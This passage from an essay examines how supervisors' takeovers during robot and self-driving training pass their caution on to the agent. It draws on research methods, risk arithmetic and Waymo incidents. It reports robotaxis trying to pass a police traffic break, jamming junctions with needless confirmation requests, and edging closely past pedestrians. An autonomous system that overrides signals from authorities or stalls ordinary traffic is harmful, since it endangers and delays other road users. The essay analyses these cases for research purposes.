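In total, the finished policies succeeded in 58 of 60 attempts, compared with 57 before, and took 39 to 52% less time. Much of the slowness in the human data was evidently unnecessary, but some of it was needed. When the team simply ran the first-stage policy at three times its normal speed, it still inserted the peg in 19 of 20 attempts, but its successes with the tape and drawer fell from 19 to 5.

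In the same study, an ordinary policy, which learns path and speed together, took an average of 18.0 seconds to insert the peg when trained only on demonstrations and 31.7 seconds after the team added takeovers to its training. Inherited caution may not explain all of this increase. The policy also succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, up from 9, and because the averages cover only successful attempts, the later one probably includes some difficult attempts of a kind the earlier policy had failed. The ordinary policy's average time fell slightly on the other two tasks. When path and speed were separate, the average time for the peg rose less, from 14.3 to 17.7 seconds.

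Separating speed from path doesn't help with caution that changes the path, such as a wide detour or a refusal to approach. It also assumes that the robot's surroundings don't change unless the robot acts. PathTime-VLA treats a pause as extra time between two points, which the later training can shorten. This is fine for a robot using a microwave, but a car that halves its wait at a junction may pull out in front of a lorry.

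### What a measure of success can leave out

All these methods need someone to define a measure of success. In the example of the household robot that works near a glass jar, the operator steers around the jar, which adds 2 seconds, while the direct route hits it 1% of the time. If the reward covers only finishing the job quickly, a method that works perfectly will teach the robot to take the direct route. Training will remove the operator's detour as an inefficiency, even though it was the system's only information about the jar.

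The engineers could include the jar in the reward, but they would have to choose a penalty for breaking it, which is the number Ruth and Tom disagreed on. The detour is worthwhile if 1% of that penalty is more than 2 seconds, so the penalty would have to exceed 200 seconds.

Robot researchers often handle safety outside the reward. HIL-SERL uses a low-level controller that limits how the arm responds to commands, and Teegavarapu and colleagues restrict their arm to a box of permitted positions. Such limits prevent foreseeable damage but don't cover a hazard that only the operator noticed.

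Counting steps has a similar drawback. ROVE and π\*0.6 both treat faster completion as better. An operator who slows down for a good reason therefore looks inefficient unless the recordings include enough failures from people or robots who did not slow down, and careful operators cause few of those failures.

### Sorting takeovers before training

Engineers who lack a trustworthy reward can try to remove the misleading takeovers instead. The simplest way is to ask. After each takeover, the supervisor could press one of a few buttons or leave a short voice note, and the answer would determine how the training uses the record:

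| Supervisor's reason | Possible use in training |
|---|---|
| The agent was about to cause damage | Copy the correction and penalise what led to it |
| I could not tell what it had detected | No penalty until someone checks the sensor record |
| The movement was uncomfortable | Use it only if comfort is part of the task |
| My instructions say to take over when in doubt | Replay it in simulation first |
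| The agent was too slow or stuck | Copy the correction if it saved time |

This takes little effort, but people don't always know their own reasons, and a supervisor who worries about blame is unlikely to press a button to report that they were nervous.

Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues at Porsche (2026) sort takeovers for a different purpose in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. They separate mandatory takeovers, which the system's design requires, from voluntary ones, in which drivers adjust the car to their taste. In an earlier road study, drivers had noted their reasons for taking over, and most takeovers were voluntary changes unrelated to traffic. The researchers report that neural networks can tell the two kinds apart automatically.

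The system is designed to learn from the voluntary takeovers because the aim is to satisfy the driver. At each place on the route, it sets the speed to roughly the average of the car's previous speed and the driver's. Suppose the car takes a bend at 80 km/h and the driver brakes to 60. Next time, the car takes it at about 70. If the driver keeps braking to 60, the car's next two speeds are about 65 and 62.5.

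The team tested this with 43 people in a driving simulator. The share of driving time affected by an intervention fell from 55% to 23%, and average satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.3 out of 5. Everyone tried the ordinary system first, so practice may explain part of the change. In a private car, adopting the driver's caution is the purpose of the system. A company that trains robotaxis could instead use the same sorting to exclude voluntary takeovers, as Zhou and colleagues do with the casual takeovers in their robotaxi data. But that would also exclude takeovers in which drivers pressed the accelerator because the car was too timid.

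Sorting errors matter more when precautionary takeovers are common. If a log contains 100 necessary takeovers and 900 precautionary ones, a program that classifies 90% of each kind correctly keeps 90 necessary takeovers and, by mistake, 90 precautionary ones. The precautionary share falls from 90% to 50%, a large improvement that still leaves plenty of caution in the data. The program also discards 10 necessary takeovers, any of which could be the only record of a rare danger.

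In the Porsche study, the simulated route contained only situations the system could handle, so the researchers trained on every takeover without sorting them. The car therefore also learned from accidental takeovers, and the affected drivers found it irritating to undo the effects. Schwager and colleagues suggest learning only where a driver intervenes consistently. This would filter out accidental takeovers but, as with SiLRI, would keep those a driver consistently makes out of fear.

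### Finding out what would have happened

Engineers could sort takeovers more easily if they knew what would have happened otherwise. They can estimate this by replaying the situation in simulation without the takeover, as Google did to count how many of its test drivers' takeovers had prevented a contact. For training, they would need to score each replay on the whole task objective, including time. A merge that saves 10 seconds and risks a 200-second conflict is worthwhile if the chance of conflict is below 5%. So if well under 5% of the replays end in a conflict, the takeover was precautionary.

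A single replay is of little use, because even a bad merge usually goes well. If the chance of conflict is 8%, engineers who ran 100 replays would expect about eight conflicts, give or take three, which is too close to the limit of five. With 1,000 replays, they would expect about 80, give or take nine, which is well above the limit of 50.

Instead of deleting a precautionary takeover, engineers could also add the simulated merges from the replays to the training set, so the agent would see what merging leads to. But they would have to trust how the simulator models other drivers. If the simulated drivers always brake to let the car merge, the supervisor's takeovers will all look needless, and the agent will learn to rely on braking that real drivers may not do.

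Where mistakes do little harm, supervisors could register an objection without taking control. A person watching a robot move plastic cups might hold down a button whenever they would have stepped in, while the robot carries on. The agent can then learn from both the objection and the outcome, which a takeover would have hidden, and the supervisor finds out whether the worry was justified. In the earlier calculation with a supervisor who objected to 90% of merges, letting the car finish raised the largest safe penalty from 0.89 to 8.9 seconds.

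This suits simulators and software agents whose actions someone can hold back, such as an agent that drafts emails into a folder, but not a car near pedestrians. Even there, people may object more freely if pressing the button interrupts nothing, or care less if the cups are plastic, so their objections may differ from real takeovers.

### Changing when takeovers happen

Engineers can also try to prevent precautionary takeovers by giving supervisors written rules. The instruction "Take over if you have any doubts" produces many such takeovers. Rules for data collection could instead require supervisors to let the robot try for ten seconds unless it is about to touch a person or something breakable, and to return control as soon as the robot is free. They could also require supervisors to step in after a long stall, so that the robot can't avoid takeovers by doing nothing.

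Rules of this kind would make different supervisors' takeovers easier to compare, but a manager who fears blame will write a cautious rule, and every operator will apply it. On public roads, the company may reasonably want the cautious rule anyway. It could then record which instructions were in force during each takeover, and keep takeovers made under the cautious rule out of the data used to teach the agent how fast to drive.

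A more radical solution is to let software decide when to step in. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues monitor whether a robot is making progress. Their value estimate V rises from about 0 at the start of a task to 1 at the end, and the program computes a risk score from its recent changes:

$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma_r^{\,i}\,\big(\varepsilon - \Delta V_{t-i}\big)$$

ΔV is the progress made in one step, ε is the expected progress per step, and γ_r gives older steps less weight. Suppose ε is 0.02 and the last five steps are weighted equally. A robot that stalls at V = 0.4 for those steps falls short by 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, so its score is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. A robot that progresses at the expected rate scores zero. When the score is high enough, the program finds a similar situation in its memory of past takeovers and steers the robot towards a better position that followed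 that situation.

The same research group tested this system against HIL-SERL on five tasks, then tested both again on a slightly different set in *UniIntervene++*, a 2026 follow-up that introduces a new version:

| System | Success, first test | Human control, first test | Success, follow-up | Human control, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% | 83.7% | 18.8% |
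| UniIntervene++ | not tested | not tested | 89.7% | 0.8% |

In the follow-up, UniIntervene no longer had a higher success rate, but it still reduced human effort. Its value estimate comes from recordings of earlier successes and failures and isn't updated as the robot improves, so its help can become outdated.

The new version learns during training when to help. It chooses between the robot's own policy, a program that steers the robot back to a demonstrated path, and a program that plans movements from the positions of the objects. It receives a small penalty each time it uses either of the two helper programs. It also reserves periods in which the robot must act without them, unless a person steps in for safety, and these periods become longer if the robot does well. A human supervisor who did the same would regularly get evidence of how much the robot had improved, unlike a supervisor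 who stops nine merges out of ten.

An automatic trigger is not affected by nerves or fear of an employer's blame, but it responds only to what its value estimate covers. A trigger based on stalled progress would let a robot arm keep moving quickly towards a glass jar, because the arm is making good progress until contact. The human on standby would have to catch such cases, and those takeovers would still reflect that person's attitude to risk. UniIntervene's recovery movements also come from recorded runs, so they may be slow if the people in those runs moved slowly.

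### Making the risk level a setting

Caution would be less of a problem if engineers could adjust it after training. One way to allow this is to train a critic that predicts the distribution of outcomes for each action instead of only the average. The agent could then choose the action with the best CVaR, which is the average over the worst share α of outcomes, and engineers could set α.

For the merge that saves 10 seconds and has a 1% chance of a 200-second conflict, the CVaR is 10 − 2/α seconds. At α = 10% it is −10, so the car waits. At α = 50% it is +6, so the car merges. A company could use the lower α for tests on public roads and the higher one for commercial service, with the same trained network. Nobody would need to retrain the car to remove a supervisor's fear of merging, because α would set the car's level of caution and anyone could inspect it.

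This requires good data about rare events, because the more cautious the setting, the more the car's behaviour depends on a handful of them. After 1,000 merges the car would have had about ten conflicts, but the number could easily have been seven or thirteen by chance. At α = 100%, that difference changes the estimated value of merging only from 8.6 to 7.4 seconds. At α = 5%, it changes the value from −18 to −42 seconds.

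Some existing systems have part of what is needed. The value function that Amin and colleagues train for π\*0.6 predicts a probability for each of 201 possible values, which their method then averages. An engineer could instead average only the worst 5% of that distribution. But the network learns from demonstrations and from both old and new policies, so a poor outcome in its predictions may reflect an earlier policy's mistakes rather than a danger that the present robot faces.

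PathTime-VLA already has a speed setting that engineers can change without retraining, but speed is only loosely related to risk. A car that drives everywhere at half speed may still pull into a gap that is too small, and stopping on a motorway is dangerous.

If there is no usable reward, engineers could base the caution setting on the supervisors. Even when engineers can't isolate a supervisor's risk attitude, they could label each correction with the time a merge must save before that supervisor allows it, such as 40 seconds for one driver and 4 for another. A policy that takes this number as an input would learn to drive in either style, and the company could choose a value when it puts the car into service.

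The engineers would have to make sure that cautious and relaxed supervisors watched the agent in similar conditions. If the driver with the 40-second threshold always worked at night and the other always worked by day, the policy would have been trained on no examples of relaxed driving in the dark, which is the behaviour it would need if someone set the number to 4 after sunset.

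## When an agent should keep its supervisor's caution

Inherited caution goes beyond what the task objective justifies, but removing it can still be a mistake because the objective may leave things out, as in the example of the glass jar. An engineer and a supervisor may disagree about a merge because the supervisor has misjudged the road or because the engineer is wrong about what matters.

### Harms that nobody wrote down

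On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers slowed traffic on a Bay Area freeway so that debris could be cleared. A driverless Waymo tried to pass them, and officers had to block it with their cars, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that he had never heard of the manoeuvre when he first encountered one, but he slowed down because the officer swerving in front of him evidently didn't want him to speed past.

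An objective that rewards prompt arrival without collisions would penalize his slowing down. Replaying the situation in simulation might not help either, since Hogan thinks the robotaxi would probably have avoided hitting anything. The danger was that workers or police further along might have believed the road was closed. A safety driver who braked behind the patrol car would have supplied caution that the objective lacked, and a filter that kept only takeovers that prevented a collision would have discarded it.

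Keeping needless caution is also easier to undo than dropping caution that was needed. Suppose supervisors keep braking at one junction, and engineers want a month to find out why. If the car waits at 1,000 merges during that month and the braking turns out to have been needless, the delays add up to 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. But if the supervisors were braking because a hedge hides cyclists, waiting at those merges may save a life.

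This is a good reason to keep unexplained caution while somebody investigates it, but not to keep it forever, because the same argument would justify never driving the car. The argument is stronger for a supervisor who brakes at one junction than for one who brakes at every merge, because only the first has identified a specific place where something might be wrong.

### An agent that is pessimistic about what it doesn't know

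Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that avoids new kinds of harm without anyone having to list them. The agent has a large set of world-models, which are programs that predict what will follow from each action. It assigns each one a probability and updates the probabilities as it observes the world. At every step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, β, and then picks the plan that does best in the least favourable of them:

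$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

Here 𝓜^β is the set of models it has kept, and V is the expected reward from following plan π if model ν is true.

For the merge that saves 10 seconds and risks a 200-second conflict, the agent might have three models:

| World-model | Probability | Chance of conflict | Value of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 90% | 1% | +8 s |
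| Unusually aggressive drivers | 8% | 10% | −10 s |
| A faulty sensor | 2% | 50% | −90 s |

Merging is worth 4.6 seconds when averaged over all three models, so a risk-neutral agent would merge. With β at 85%, the pessimistic agent keeps only the first model and also merges. With β at 95%, it must keep the first two, finds that merging could be worth −10 seconds, and waits.

An agent that always waited would never find out which model was right, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who chooses the action whenever the agent asks. Before each step, the agent draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's habits at random, according to their probabilities. It uses them to calculate the value of letting the mentor act, and it asks the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. In the example, it will usually draw the model with ordinary traffic.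 If it also draws a mentor who merges, asking looks worth 8 seconds and waiting looks worth nothing, so it may well ask. Each time the mentor merges without incident, the two models that predict worse outcomes become less probable.

In the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The safety guarantee concerns any event E that has never happened before. In simplified notation, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own choice is at most

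$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(E)}$$

where w(E) is the starting probability of a model that matches the real world until E happens and then gives no reward ever again. If w(E) is 1% and β is 99.99%, the probability is at most 1%. If β is only 99%, the formula gives 100%, which guarantees nothing.

The proof relies on the fact that no observation can distinguish this pessimistic model from reality until E happens, so the model stays in the set if β is high enough. Causing E is worth nothing in that model, so the agent does something else. If every plan might be worth nothing, it asks the mentor.

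The guarantee covers any novel event, harmful or not. Passing a police roadblock would count if it had never happened before, and so would a safe merge in light snow. Cohen and Hutter also prove, under similar conditions, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that its mentor would never take. So if the mentor refuses every merge in snow, such an agent will probably never make one either.

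A mentor who is only sometimes cautious has a different effect. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns ½. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. By analogy, a nervous mentor who lets some merges go ahead gives the agent a chance to learn that merging is worthwhile.

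No company could install this agent in a car. The calculations are feasible only with a very simple set of models, one of those models has to describe the world correctly, and nobody knows how long the agent would take to match its mentor. The theorem also doesn't cover disasters that the mentor causes. But the paper offers a reason to value what careful people do as well as what they object to. A person may not recognise that an agent's actions are leading to a disaster, and so not take over in time, even though they would never have taken those actions themselves.

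### What passengers want

If comfort is part of the task and passengers would rather wait 10 seconds for a wider gap in traffic, a car that waits is doing what they want. But takeovers reflect what the supervisor finds comfortable, and passengers may feel differently.

The Porsche study comes closest to testing the adoption of people's preferences, because its supervisors were also the customers. Schwager and colleagues recruited 29 men and 14 women internally, all regular users of driver assistance, to drive a 4.5 km simulated country road. The system controlled only the car's speed. It never exceeded the legal limit, reached each lower limit exactly at the sign, and sped up only after passing the sign for a higher one. Participants could correct it by pressing either pedal or changing the set speed.

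With the adaptive version, satisfaction with the car's speed rose from 3.1 to 4.1 out of 5, and 40 of the 43 participants rated the adapted speeds higher. Six people still preferred the original system overall. Several participants attributed such a preference to the lack of communication, since the car might display 70 km/h while driving faster or slower with no explanation.

Schwager and colleagues do not report whether the car became faster or slower on average, but their examples suggest that some drivers made it less cautious. In one recording from an earlier road study, a driver pressed the accelerator four times while approaching two lower speed limits, and explained that they wanted to slow down later and more smoothly. In the simulator, one participant kept adjusting the speed where the limit rose. A system that never exceeds the limit is more likely to seem too slow than too fast,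 so the result might not apply to a less cautious car. Some earlier studies that the team cites found that people like an automated car to drive as they do, while others found that people want it to be more defensive.

Even when a supervisor's caution is a sincere preference, the agent may not be right to keep it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes between treating an agent as a proxy for its user and treating it as an off-the-shelf tool. A proxy should copy its user's attitude to risk, like an assistant who knows whether you would rather gamble on a popular restaurant or book a mediocre one. A tool should have an attitude that developers set, or at least tightly limit, to get good results. A private car that learns how its owner likes to take bends is plausibly a proxy for its user, but a robotaxi that copies its safety driver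 is a proxy for somebody who may never ride in it as a customer.

Some customers want less caution than they used to get. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, interviewed a San Francisco resident with nearly 3,000 minutes of Waymo rides. She used to avoid taking the cars downtown, and once got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle. She now happily takes them there, although they sometimes startle her by passing very close to other cars.

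### What hesitation costs everyone else

The strongest objection to keeping a supervisor's caution applies when that caution comes from fear of blame. A safety driver who counts a 200-second conflict as 400 is adding the unpleasantness of an inquiry into their own conduct. If the car learns from this, passengers will wait at junctions because the driver feared being interviewed, even though that interview will never take place.

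The company may reply that it will be blamed too, and Clatterbuck and colleagues note that agents with a reckless attitude to risk can expose their developers to legal, reputational and moral liability. But if the task objective already counts the victim's loss, adding the damages the company pays for it counts the same loss twice. Any further penalty for bad publicity is a business decision, and the company should make it openly instead of letting the agent learn it from nervous test drivers' takeovers.

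Hesitation also delays other road users and can endanger them. Suppose five cars are queuing behind the robotaxi and are delayed as long as it is. A merge then saves the six cars 60 seconds in total, and a conflict delays them by 1,200. If the chance of a conflict is 0.01, merging saves an average of 60 − 0.01 × 1,200 = 48 seconds. A supervisor who thinks only about their own car counts a sixth of this. A car that brakes for no visible reason also forces the driver behind to react, and that driver may be too close to stop.

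Waymo gave this kind of reason for changing how its cars drive. Its director of product management, Chris Ludwick, told Bindley that overly passive cars become disruptive, and that making them "confidently assertive" was necessary for expanding in San Francisco. A Waymo will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. electrive's *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) describes cars that hesitate less, pass obstacles more closely and overtake more quickly.

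Later that December, a power cut in San Francisco showed that a precaution can add to congestion when many cars take it at once. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. Waymo set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was small, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, and so many requested confirmation that a backlog formed and some of them added to the congestion. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his home, and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up. Waymo has since been changing the software so that its cars cross more decisively during power cuts.

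None of these accounts links the cars' caution to takeovers, and the confirmation checks were a deliberate design choice. The accounts also don't specify how much time other drivers lost. In March 2026, witnesses in Culver City saw Waymos repeatedly get stuck on a right turn and force traffic to go around them, but FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* could not establish whether the cause was caution or a fault. The claim that hesitation harms others is plausible, but the only evidence for it here is anecdotes and the company's own explanation.

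Bolder driving also creates problems for bystanders. A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front, and police stopped another Waymo for an illegal U-turn. Another resident dislikes being stuck behind a Waymo that makes a full stop on an empty street, but doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge when a rolling stop would be safe. Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. That figure covers its whole driverless service, so we can't tell from it whether the more assertive style made anyone safer.

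### One merge or a million

A supervisor judges one merge at a time, while engineers decide how a whole fleet will merge. Thoma (2022) argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that this difference can change which choice is right. It is often unclear on whose behalf an agent decides, which she calls the moral proxy problem. A self-driving car may stand in for the individual who would otherwise be driving, or for the designers and regulators who control thousands of cars.

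In one of Thoma's examples, a car approaches a person who is stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it kills that person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average (0.002 against 0.003), but Thoma expects many drivers to stay in their lane to rule out killing two people, and she finds this neither irrational nor immoral. For a designer who settles 100,000 such cases at once, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200, with only about a 0.7% chance of more than 250 deaths. It seems unreasonable for the designer to insist on staying in lane.

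The same happens with the +8-second merge. Ruth, the risk-averse supervisor introduced earlier, judges a merge by the average of its worst 5% of outcomes, which is −30 seconds. Suppose she instead has to approve or reject a whole batch of merges, and applies the same rule to the total time saved:

| Merges in the batch | Average total | Average of the worst 5% | Chance of losing time overall |
|---|---|---|---|
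| 1 | +8 s | −30 s | 1% |
| 10 | +80 s | −118 s | 10% |
| 50 | +400 s | +38 s | 1.4% |
| 100 | +800 s | +310 s | 0.05% |

Ruth would stop each of these merges if she considered it alone, but she would approve a hundred of them together, with the same attitude to risk. A fleet that copied her caution about single merges would lose 8 million seconds, or about 2,200 hours, over a million merges.

Thoma does not accuse the individual driver of inconsistency, because the driver never faces the combined choice. But she adds in a note that people who face a risky decision very often may have reason to be risk-neutral about it. A safety driver passes junctions all day, so Ruth's caution at a routine merge is hard to defend even as an individual driver's choice. Her caution is easier to defend in an emergency that most drivers will never face.

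The calculation assumes that one conflict doesn't make another more likely. The 1% could instead be the chance that the merging software has a flaw that makes every merge end in a conflict. In that case, making the same choice more often wouldn't spread the risk at all. A single merge would still save 8 seconds on average, but if nobody stopped the fleet, a million merges would either save 10 million seconds or lose 190 million, and the average of the worst 5% of outcomes would be a loss of 30 million seconds.

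Cars that run the same software in the same city are not independent. During the power cut, they requested help at the same time, and some blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that such a jam may be hard to clear if remote staff treat each car separately instead of as part of a system. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), a short version of Thoma's argument, gives a related reason for taking the designers' view, which is that designers can consider which set of driving styles is safest for everybody once the cars interact.

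Repeating a merge many times doesn't correct a wrong estimate of its risk. If the true chance of a conflict is 6%, each merge loses 2 seconds on average, and a million merges lose about 2 million seconds. A supervisor who brakes because the odds are worse than the engineers think is right to do so however many merges there are. Thoma's argument therefore counts against giving bad outcomes extra weight, but not against caution based on better information.

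It also doesn't show that the individual's view should always give way. People reasonably disagree about risk, and Thoma takes seriously the idea that companies and governments should not impose one attitude on everybody. Owners may also feel responsible for what their cars do, and may have to live with the memory of a crash they would have tried to avoid. One principle she discusses is that designers who don't know a person's attitude should adopt the most cautious one that is still reasonable. She concludes that designers who follow individuals' caution accept results that are almost certainly worse overall, while designers who ignore it make choices that many individuals would reject.

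For robotaxis, the designers' view seems stronger at ordinary junctions. The passenger hasn't chosen how the car merges, and the drivers around it haven't chosen to share the risk. Their interests still need protecting. If the passenger saves 10 seconds and a conflict mostly delays other people, a policy that saves time overall may do so partly at their expense.

### Testing where the caution comes from

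Engineers could find out how much of a supervisor's caution to keep by changing one influence on the supervisor at a time. Take the supervisor who thinks the chance of a conflict is 4% and, for fear of blame, counts the loss as 400 seconds. They allow a merge only if it saves more than 0.04 × 400 = 16 seconds. If the company credibly promises that nobody will blame them, they count the loss as 200 and require 8 seconds. If engineers then convince them that the chance is really 1%, they require 2 seconds, which is what the task objective justifies. (Correcting the odds first would lower the requirement to 4 seconds and then to 2, so the share due to each cause depends on the order, but the end point doesn't.)

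| Source of the caution | Test | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about the task | Ask what the supervisor noticed, then check it against sensor records and the results of similar merges | Keep it while checking, and add any real hazard to the objective |
| A preference of the people affected | Let passengers and other road users compare the cautious and the bolder behaviour, with the delay stated | Keep it if they accept the delay, within limits that protect everyone else |
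| The supervisor's private stake | Remove the threat of blame and leave the road, the car and the odds unchanged | Remove whatever part of the caution disappears |

Each test can mislead. A supervisor may notice a hazard without being able to describe it, so a blank answer doesn't prove there was no hazard. Passengers may misjudge a danger they have never seen. Safety drivers may not believe a promise from their employer, in which case their caution will persist and seem to come from something other than fear of blame.

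Ruth would still require 40 seconds after all of this, because she knows the odds and isn't worried about blame. Her remaining caution comes from her own attitude to risk, and the agent should keep it only if the people who bear the risk and the delay share that attitude. At a routine merge, they have good reason not to share it. For a rare choice like the one between the stumbling pedestrian and the two people in the other car, they might well agree with her, and designers should ask them before training her caution out of the agent.
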